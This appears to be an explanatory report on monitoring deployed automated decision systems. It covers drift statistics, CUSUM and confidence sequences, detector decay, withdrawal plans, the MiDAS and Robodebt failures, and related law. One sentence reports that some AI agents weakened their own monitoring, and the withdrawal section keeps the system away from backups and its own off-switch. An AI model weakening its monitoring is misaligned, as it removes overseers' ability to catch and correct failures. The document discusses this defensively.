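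The rule for returning to human approval can trigger more quickly than the rule for extending autonomy, because a temporary return usually does less harm than letting faulty software keep deciding without review. In the example, software with a 0.2% rate of minor errors would have about a 2% chance of being returned to human approval in any block of 100 patients. At a 3% rate, the chance would be about 81%. Statistical alarms can detect smaller changes after release, but a simple count like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute.

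Going back a stage also requires enough reviewers. If the software issues 1,000 prescriptions a day and a physician needs three minutes to check each, returning to prior approval takes 50 hours of physicians' time every day. The gate should specify who will do these reviews, or limit daily prescriptions to the number the available physicians could review.

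## Watching for change after release and withdrawing autonomy

Software that has passed every stage gate can still become unsafe, because the evidence for passing it came from past cases and an earlier version. Drift is the statistical term for a change over time in the cases or the error rate. An organisation that lets software act alone therefore has to keep measuring after release, and it needs a plan for withdrawing the software's autonomy.

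### What can change

| What changes | Example at a payment firm | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | Christmas shoppers make larger purchases | Usually in the recorded inputs |
| The correct answers | Fraudsters start to imitate ordinary purchases | Often only in labels |
| The system | A new model version or a broken data feed | In release records and checks on the feed |
| The detector | A new exclusion or a new grading model | In tests with known bad cases |

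Researchers call a change in the cases covariate drift. In concept drift, the correct answer changes for cases that look the same as before.

The recorded data may not show which change has happened. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. If people listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them will cancel. If the software fails to match some subscribers to their listening records and fills the gaps with zeros, recorded activity also falls, but nobody has become more likely to cancel. A real fall in listening may require retraining the model, while the software fault needs to be repaired.

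### Why stable inputs don't show a stable error rate

Because labels arrive late, many organisations monitor the inputs instead, but this can miss a large rise in fraud. Suppose a firm approves a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and criminals add another 1,000 that look like grocery shopping. The fraud rate doubles, but only about one payment in a thousand is new. Any change in the average amount or time of day will be much smaller than the normal difference between a Monday and a Saturday.

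*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a monitor that used no labels on about 590,000 online transactions with artificially added drift. The monitor detected every change that affected the inputs, in every time window, but missed the change that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. No monitor that used only the inputs could have detected that change, because the inputs stayed the same.

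Changed inputs can also be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted images of handwritten digits and checked whether a model's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently raise it that much. Moving the digits within the image did, although people would probably consider that the mildest distortion. An alarm triggered by any change in the images would not have distinguished this harmful distortion from the other two.

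### What label-free accuracy estimates assume

Some methods estimate a model's current accuracy without current labels. One reweights old labelled cases to resemble today's mix. It assumes that cases with the same recorded data still have the same chance of each outcome. Another, called optimal transport, matches today's cases to old labelled ones and uses the old outcomes as their labels. It assumes that only the recorded data have changed, as they would after a recording fault.

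Leest and colleagues compared both methods with a baseline that assumed accuracy hadn't changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| What had really changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The data feed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

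Each method works well when its assumption holds but does worse than using no method when that assumption fails. When both things changed, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

A third approach estimates the error rate from the model's own confidence. If the model gives its decisions an average 99.9% chance of being right, the estimated error rate is 0.1%. This requires the stated chances to match reality, and concept drift disrupts that match. In the grocery example, the model's confidence would not change, so the estimate would stay at 0.1%. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically overstate the model's performance just when an accurate figure matters most.

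*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data correctly under every kind of change, because the same unlabelled data can be compatible with different error rates. Any such estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the change, however much unlabelled data is collected. Label-free checks are useful for finding broken feeds and deciding when to audit more, but they can't replace audits.

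### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe system will pass at some point, and also that a healthy one will trigger a false alarm. If a team tests an unchanging system every day, and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. The chance grows more slowly if the team instead recalculates a single interval from all the data so far, because each day's calculation reuses earlier data. But it keeps growing, and Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise an alarm about a stable model.

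*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms from the common practice of repeating a test on a rolling window of recent results. On two datasets in which nothing changed, they occurred in 75% and 67% of runs. A team could divide the 5% false-alarm limit among all its future checks, but Podkopaev and Ramdas show that this makes the test much less sensitive, because the division ignores the overlap between checks.

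### Detecting a doubled error rate

With a sequential likelihood-ratio test, an organisation can check for a change in the error rate after every audit. Suppose the normal error rate is 0.1%, and the organisation wants to know if it doubles to 0.2%. The test starts with evidence of 1. Each error multiplies the evidence by 0.002/0.001 = 2, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which is slightly below 1. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the organisation checks.

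Once the rate has doubled, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

0.002 × ln(2) + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.000387

per audit. Reaching ln(20) ≈ 3.0 therefore takes about 7,700 audits on average, or 26 days at 300 random audits a day. The true average is up to six days longer, because each error doubles the evidence and the last one usually carries it past 20. At a million decisions a day, the system makes about 52,000 bad decisions in those 26 days, 26,000 more than it would have made at the old rate.

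This calculation assumes that the test starts on the day of the change. If the test started 100 days before the change, the evidence will typically have fallen to about 1/10,000 by then and will take about 105 days to reach 20.

#### A control chart: CUSUM

The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", solves this by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. After each audit,

new score = max(0, old score + step)

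where the step is ln(p₁/p₀) for an error and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) for a correct decision. Here p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the raised rate that the chart should detect. In the example, an error adds 0.693 and a correct decision subtracts 0.001. With the alarm at ln(20), the chart needs at least five errors fairly close together.

If the score is at zero when the error rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 20 days on average. However, the chart no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. If the error rate stays at 0.1%, the chart raises a false alarm about every 230 days. An organisation that finds this too frequent can raise the alarm threshold, but real increases will then take longer to detect.

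Larger rises are quicker to detect, as *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a related method. If the error rate jumped to 1%, the likelihood-ratio test would reach 20 in less than two days. A rise to 0.12% might go unnoticed for a very long time, because the score tends to fall whenever the true rate is below about 0.144%. The organisation therefore has to decide which rises it is prepared to miss when it chooses p₁.

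#### A confidence sequence

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm but doesn't estimate the error rate. A confidence sequence gives a range for the rate that remains valid however often someone looks at it. One version tests every possible error rate m with its own running evidence:

evidence against m = the product of (1 + λ × (x − m)) over all audits so far

Here x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The number λ sets how strongly each result counts, and the organisation must choose it before seeing that result. If m is the true rate, the chance that the evidence against it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The lower bound is the smallest m whose evidence hasn't reached 20. With λ = 1 and rare errors, it is approximately

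lower bound = (number of errors × ln(2) − ln(20)) / number of audits

The table applies this after the rate has doubled to 0.2%, assuming a typical number of errors.

| Days since the change | Audits | Errors | Ordinary 95% lower bound | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 6 | 0.087% | 0.039% |
| 20 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.115% | 0.089% |
| 26 | 7,800 | 16 | 0.129% | 0.104% |
| 60 | 18,000 | 36 | 0.149% | 0.122% |

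The ordinary bound passes 0.1% sooner, but it is valid only for a single check on a day chosen in advance. Methods that adjust λ as results arrive can bring the lower bound closer to the true rate.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current error rate is above the upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. The original rate is itself an estimate, and its uncertainty can delay the alarm a lot. If the organisation found 10 errors in 10,000 audits before release, the upper bound is about 0.17%, so a doubled rate of 0.2% would barely exceed it. Comparing the current rate with a fixed risk limit, which the method also allows, avoids this problem.

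A method that bounds the average error rate since monitoring began can be slow to show a recent increase. If the rate is 0.1% for 100 days and then doubles, the average takes another 100 days to reach 0.15%. Restarting the calculation regularly helps, provided the organisation allows for the extra chances of a false alarm.

Choosing what to measure matters as much as choosing the test. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and tests whether the model still identifies the riskier loans, so a recession that raises everyone's risk evenly shouldn't trigger it. This helps show whether the model or the economy has got worse, but a lender with a limit on total defaults also needs to track the total.

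### Shortening the delay

The next table compares ways to detect the doubled rate. Its figures for targeted audits use the earlier stratified sample, in which the 1% of decisions with the highest risk scores contained 900 of the 1,000 bad ones. Auditors check 150 decisions a day from that 1% and 150 from the rest, and run a separate test on each group.

| Audits per day | Days to alarm | Bad decisions meanwhile |
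|---|---|---|
| 300 random, labels at once | 26 | 52,000 |
| 300 random, labels 10 days late | 36 | 72,000 |
| 3,000 random, labels at once | 2.6 | 5,200 |
| 150 high-risk and 150 others, if errors double in both groups | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 150 high-risk and 150 others, if all new errors have low scores | 30 | 60,000 |

Getting labels nine days sooner would prevent about 18,000 bad decisions without any extra audits. Targeted audits can detect a rise in errors much faster than random ones because errors are common in the high-risk group, where it takes only about 76 audits to detect an increase in the error rate from 9% to 18%. But they are slightly slower than random audits if the new errors look harmless, as a fraudster would want them to, so there is good reason to keep a share of the audits random.

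An organisation can also start with few audits and add more when it sees a warning. If it does 300 audits a day until the evidence reaches 5, then 3,000 a day until it reaches 20, the alarm comes after about 15 days instead of 26, and the system makes about 30,000 bad decisions instead of 52,000. The test remains valid because the number of audits depends only on past results. A system that hasn't changed has at most a 20% chance of ever triggering the extra audits.

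*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with prediction-powered inference, which combines human and model labels. The extended method raised alarms sooner in tests on images, language models and telecommunications. As with single estimates, the benefit is likely to be much smaller at error rates near 0.1%.

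### When the alarm itself is wrong

The guarantees assume that errors arrive independently when nothing has changed. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor on software that corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor was designed to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. It raised an alarm in all 135 runs on real data, as did CUSUM-type versions. Real data can drift, but the monitor also raised alarms in all 60 runs when they fed the full system artificial data without drift. When the same code was given independent scores, it raised alarms in at most 1 of 60 runs.

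Each alarm automatically changed how the software adapted to new data, and at one point in a weather series this made its error 12 times as large as it would have been without the monitor.

Audited decisions can be linked too, and five errors about one customer could trigger the CUSUM chart above. Before relying on a monitor, an organisation should run it on records from a stable period and count the alarms. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) reports a CUSUM-type test run on the correctness labels of a system that reuses stored answers to customers' questions. The test raised no false alarm for a company whose data were stable, but one series without alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

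### How the detector decays

#### Exclusions that nobody removes

People often stop a detector's false alarms by setting it to ignore certain cases. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) tracks these exclusions in SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Over nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions stayed in force for at least three years. They lasted just as long when the collection had no other rule for the same type of attack.

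An attacker without special privileges could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions based on a file's name or location by choosing a suitable filename. The study covers the text of shared rules, so it doesn't show how many attacks companies missed as a result. But exclusions probably build up elsewhere for the same reason. Someone has to deal with a noisy rule today, whereas nobody is responsible for removing an old exclusion, which requires knowing why it exists.

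Suppose each exclusion hides 1% of the remaining bad decisions from a detector that starts with 90% recall. After 20 exclusions, recall is about 74%. Because the false-alarm rate has also fallen, the people handling the alarms may think the detector has improved. Giving each exclusion an owner, a written reason and an expiry date would make someone reconsider it. Rerunning the known bad cases after every new exclusion would show how much it reduces recall on those cases, and a few random audits of excluded decisions would catch harms that the known cases don't cover.

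#### Changed graders and reviewers

The measured error rate can also change because the grader changed. Li's remedy is to have the current grading model repeatedly re-score a set of human-labeled cases, called anchors. The cases and their labels never change, so a shift in the scores must come from the grader.

Li tested this with a real switch from one Gemini model to another. With 200 anchors and a re-score after every fifth ordinary case, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and a re-score after every twentieth case, it detected the change in only 7% of runs. Using too few anchors can also cause the monitor to wrongly attribute a change in the grader to the product. In a test with an artificially harsher grader, the monitor with the smaller set wrongly reported a worse product in 48 of 60 runs.

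The same idea can work for human reviewers, whose standards may change when staff leave or guidance is updated. A manager can add old cases that have settled labels to the normal queue, replacing them periodically so that reviewers don't recognise them.

#### Missing logs

Auditors can sample only the decisions that the system records. Suppose that 2% of decisions never reach the log, perhaps because a server fails under heavy load, and that 5% of those are wrong. If the error rate among logged decisions is 0.1%, the audits will show 0.1% although the true rate is about 0.2%. To detect missing records, an organisation can compare the number of logged decisions with an independent count, such as the number of payments the bank settled. It should also investigate when a detector's alarms suddenly stop, since the detector may have failed.

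In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. A system should therefore not have permission to change how it is monitored.

### What practitioners told NIST

The American standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

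Participants said they lacked good reference labels and asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They wanted agreed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Some had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many servers. They disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor and who should fix problems. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

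Participants also mentioned the expense of human review, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of any reward for reporting incidents. User feedback didn't seem a reliable substitute, because most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

The workshops show what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show how often monitoring fails, because the organisers worked from notes and didn't try to survey a representative group. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 94 academic and industry sources, found similar gaps. Software now does much of the observing and alerting, the review reports, while people still do most of the investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included a test in live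 use. A company buying such a tool should therefore test it on its own past incidents.

### A withdrawal plan

Rao and colleagues document the need for a response plan but don't provide one. The plan below is for the payment firm that makes a million decisions a day.

#### Trigger

The firm can use the two evidence levels described above, adding audits when the evidence reaches 5 and withdrawing autonomy when it reaches 20. Some events should trigger withdrawal without any statistics, such as one severe error, a missing log or the detector failing to catch a seeded case it previously caught. Autonomy should also lapse if audits stop, because the allowance for aging evidence will eventually use up the whole risk limit.

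The plan should name someone who can withdraw autonomy immediately, including at night. Partial versions of this already exist. Some coding assistants stop after repeated denials, and Meta pauses automation that causes an incident.

#### Fallback and spare capacity

The right fallback depends on what changed. Returning to the previous version makes sense if a new release caused the errors, but it won't help if criminals have changed their methods. If the detector is at fault, the firm can restore an older one or remove the latest exclusions.

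People cannot review all million decisions a day, which would take about 33,000 hours at two minutes each. Reviewing the riskiest 1% would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight hours each. If that group still contains 90% of the bad decisions and reviewers catch 80% of those, they would stop 1,440 of the 2,000 bad decisions a day, leaving 560, which is fewer than the 1,000 a day before the change. If the new errors have low risk scores, the firm has to hold or refuse whole classes of payment until it understands the problem.

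Normal auditing takes only 10 hours a day, so most of these reviewers need other work that they can leave at short notice. Jarmak recommends reserving capacity for recovery, because retries of failed tasks add to the load when a system can least handle it. Customers whose payments are on hold would probably have the same effect. Jarmak also describes a database incident in which the same access covered both the data and the means of recovering them. The automated system should therefore have no access to the backups or to the switch that withdraws its autonomy. A rehearsal will show whether the switch stops decisions or only records the request.

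#### Correcting past decisions

A participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" To backtrack, the firm first has to estimate when the errors began, which is usually well before the alarm. With a CUSUM chart, the last time the score was zero is a reasonable estimate, though searching from somewhat earlier is safer.

In the 26-day example, the system made 26 million decisions, about 52,000 of them bad. The riskiest 1% would include up to 47,000 of the bad decisions and take about 8,700 hours to review. Finding the cause is much less work. If a data feed failed, a search of the records may find every payment it affected. This works only if the firm has stored the inputs, the score and the software version for each decision.

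The firm should then reverse the wrong decisions where it can and compensate people for the rest. It also has to contact those affected, because a customer whose payment it wrongly refused may never have complained.

#### Conditions for return

Before the system acts alone again, the firm should find out what caused the errors and test the repair on the cases that went wrong. It also needs new audits of the repaired version. During these audits, the system can run silently or with human approval.

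As in acceptance sampling, a plan that allows no errors would be too strict. With 1,500 audits, a system back at its normal 0.1% error rate would fail 78% of the time. Allowing up to 12 errors in about 9,750 audits gives the same protection against a 0.2% rate, and a system at 0.1% would pass about 81% of the time. Those audits take just over three days at 3,000 a day, compared with a month at 300.

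If nobody can find the cause, good audit results may only mean that the problem has stopped temporarily. The firm could then restore autonomy for small payments first, keep the higher audit rate and set a lower alarm threshold until the system has operated again under the conditions in which it failed.

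## Legal duties to measure errors, and cases where nobody did

An organisation can stop a system from deciding alone only if someone notices that the system is failing and has the power to act. In Michigan, a government system accused people of fraud for almost two years, and most of the accusations were wrong. In Australia, another kept raising unlawful debts for almost three years after heavy public criticism began. The law now requires more checks than it did then, but many rules require a human reviewer rather than a count of errors.

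### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, decided whether the claimants had committed fraud, and collected the resulting debts by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a claimant with $6,000 in disputed benefits could owe $30,000 in total.

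Michigan had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. Its unemployment insurance agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an audit had found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. The form had only two questions, according to an April 2016 state audit quoted in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016). The first was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the second was why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. A "yes" to the first question led to a fraud finding, and so did a "no" combined with certain answers to the second. Failing to return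 the form had the same result, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Justia's summary of a federal appeal ruling. The agency usually sent its notices to an online account, which people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended.

Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging would attribute $600 in wages to this person every week, including the seven without work.

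#### What share of the findings was wrong

Officials and journalists have published several error rates for MiDAS, which cover different groups of cases.

| Cases | Number | Share that reviewers or judges did not uphold |
|---|---|---|
| First group of computer-decided cases, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All unappealed computer-decided cases | 40,195 | 85% |
| Unappealed cases that the computer referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
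| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% |
| Fraud findings that judges ruled on | Not reported | 92% |

The 93% comes from the first state review, which found no fraud in 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Carr gives it as the error rate of the whole system, but the agency's complete review found a lower rate. The 85% and 44% figures come from that complete review, reported in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). If the first 22,427 cases were among the 40,195, the error rate among the remaining computer-decided cases was about 74%, which is still very high but well below the rate in the first group.

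All these figures are the share of fraud findings that were wrong, which is one minus precision. They don't measure the share of honest claimants whom MiDAS accused or the share of real fraud it missed.

A reversal also didn't always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the agency, most people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Some other reversals reflected missing evidence. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's earlier progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of reversals among cases with staff involvement to quarterly averaging. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers were slow to do. But the agency should have had that evidence before it penalized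 these people for fraud.

Of the findings in cases referred to an investigator, 44% were wrong, which is a reason for caution about relying on human involvement. Comparing that rate with the 85% for cases the computer decided alone doesn't measure how much investigators helped, because they may have received harder cases.

#### Warning signs in Michigan

Fraud accusations rose by 500% soon after MiDAS started, according to an article by James Eland and Steve Gray in the same conference materials as Gerdes. The backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. Judges affirmed only 8% of the fraud findings they ruled on, FOX 17 reported in *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included findings they modified or sent back to the agency, so not all of those claimants were cleared.

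Few cases reached a judge. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. In a court brief supporting them, the Michigan League for Public Policy (2020) argued that many never received the decision because the agency had sent it to an old address. Some accusations concerned benefits from six years earlier. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took their money.

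Claimants who did receive the letter found no facts in it explaining the accusation. The state audit criticised this omission but found that the agency's requests for information met state requirements and those of a federal handbook. An agency could therefore follow the rules on contacting claimants and still decide most cases wrongly.

The fraud findings also brought in money. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. That growth could look like success at catching fraud. Even after the agency had stopped automatic fraud decisions, a spokesman told WDET (*Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*) that "there's nothing wrong with the system" and blamed inaccurate information from employers.

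The system made about 3,000 fraud findings a month, and an audit of 30 random ones would have exposed the problem. If 70% of findings were wrong, the sample would have included about 21 wrong findings, and the chance of seeing fewer than ten would have been below 1 in 100,000. But the auditors would have had to ask claimants and employers for weekly wages. If they had only checked whether the software averaged the quarterly wages correctly, they would have recorded many of the false accusations as correct.

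The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and reviewed the old cases after the US Department of Labor and a federal court intervened. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost homes or gone bankrupt. But in the 2023 appeal, the court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law.

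### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaging, but over a year instead of a quarter. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the government claimed that it had overpaid the person.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the person would seem to have hidden A$13,000. The tax record and the person's reports would both be correct, and the error would come from comparing them this way. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford explains in Austaxpolicy that the method assumed steady earnings all year, which is unlikely for students and others without standard full-time work.

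The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the legal rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The government had already decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

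Legally, then, the error rate was 100% among debts that rested on averaging alone. Some people may have misreported their income and been overpaid, but their debts were still unlawful because averaging couldn't establish the right amount. Cancelling all the debts was a fair remedy, but it didn't measure how many people had been overpaid.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that", he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual cases.

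Despite this, the scheme continued for almost three years. The tribunal's decisions changed the debts of the people who had appealed but didn't oblige the department to stop using averaging for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that disadvantage, disability or distress prevented some people from answering the letters. The royal commission called it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in ensuring the scheme was lawful.

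Part of Michigan's problem was missing information, because most accused people never got a hearing. In Australia, officials had been told repeatedly that the method was wrong. More audits might have added to the evidence, but someone with the authority to stop the scheme also needed to have a duty to respond.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main rules differ in whether they require a person, a measurement or both.

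| Rule | Person | Measurement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions | No specific error rate | In force |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, at least on request | No specific error rate | In force |
| UK regulator's expectations | Yes, where appropriate | Yes, against targets the organisation sets | Guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Postponed to December 2027 or later |
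| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, for complaints | Yes, for automated moderation | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact AI | Yes, for high-impact AI | In force for federal agencies |

#### Data protection law in the EU and UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

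The article doesn't require anyone to count errors. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding by itself, says organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. The regulation also imposes a general duty to keep personal data accurate, but that isn't a limit on wrong decisions.

The UK loosened its version when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. All of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator. The strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations can make other significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated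 if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so having someone merely click "approve" shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules.

#### What the UK regulator expects

The ICO's guidance is much closer to a measurement plan than the law it supports. It expects an organisation to document:

- its sampling method and sample size
- its target accuracy and the tolerance around it
- the checks that show whether errors are within that tolerance
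- every case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reason

The organisation should report the test results to senior management. Reviewers should have manageable caseloads, enough independence to challenge decisions and some influence over senior managers. The ICO also suggests falling back to manual review if performance drops below the acceptable level.

The guidance sets no numbers, so a weak plan could satisfy its wording. Suppose an organisation writes down a target accuracy of 98%, a tolerance of one percentage point and a sample of 50. If it finds one error, its measured accuracy is on target, but the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 9%. It would need about 1,600 audits to have an 80% chance of showing that the error rate is below 3% when the true rate is 2%. Stating a confidence level would make the difference between a sample of 50 and one of 1,600 obvious.

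An override log has a similar weakness, because a low override rate, like a high approval rate, can come from a good system or from careless reviewers. The ICO's optional "mystery shopping" exercises, which work much like seeded cases, could help distinguish the two. In these exercises, testers deliberately supply misleading information.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight and performance measurement for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act sets no general minimum. The provider must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's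 life.

These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A benefits agency therefore can't yet rely on the Act to make its supplier produce these figures.

#### US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. Each agency decides what error rate is acceptable, and the memorandum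 doesn't apply to state agencies such as Michigan's.

*System Errors and Due Process*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that officials should have a broader legal duty to test for serious errors and correct them. Its reasons are that judges mostly see one case at a time and agencies have little incentive to audit themselves. It draws on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who called on agencies decades ago to adopt quality assurance because fair hearings alone wouldn't make decisions accurate. Both Michigan and Robodebt fit the post's argument.

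### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is unusual because it requires companies to publish information about their automated errors. Under Article 15, online services that moderate content, except small ones, must report at least once a year on their use of automation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. Platforms also can't rely on automation alone to decide users' complaints about moderation.

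The Act doesn't define accuracy or the rate of error, and the choice of definition can greatly change the result. Suppose a platform's software scans 100 million posts and removes a million, 50,000 of them wrongly. It misses another 500,000 posts that break the rules, and the platform restores 10,000 posts after appeals.

| What "accuracy" means | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions among all scanned posts | 99,450,000 / 100,000,000 | 99.45% |
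| Removals that no appeal reversed | 990,000 / 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Correct removals among all removals (precision) | 950,000 / 1,000,000 | 95% |
| Violations removed among all violations (recall) | 950,000 / 1,450,000 | 66% |

Two platforms with the same software could report 99.45% and 66%. The 99.45% figure is high mostly because nearly all posts are harmless, and the 99% figure depends on how many users appeal. Readers can compare two platforms only if both report the numerator, the denominator and how they found the errors.

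Breaking down error rates by language can reveal failures in languages with few removals. An overall error rate of 5% could come from a rate of 4% in the languages that account for 98% of removals and 54% in the others. Platforms should also publish the number of audited posts in each language.

### Which rules would have exposed the failures

As the Michigan League for Public Policy pointed out, state law already required the agency to appoint people, called "representatives," to examine claims and decide them on the facts. The agency let software decide instead. The 44% reversal rate suggests that many false findings would have remained even if the agency had obeyed the law by sending every case to an investigator.

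Article 22 would have applied to both systems if they had operated in the EU, since it covers simple rules as well as AI. It could have forced a government to pass a law with safeguards before automating the decisions, which might have led to better notices. But the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision mostly help people who know about the decision and respond, and many people in both systems didn't.

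A more useful design would have sent conflicting records to a person before anyone was accused. The EDPS gives a nearly identical example, in which a welfare system should alert a human operator when income records conflict with what someone declared. The operator would still have needed weekly or fortnightly wage records and the authority to reject the averaged figure.

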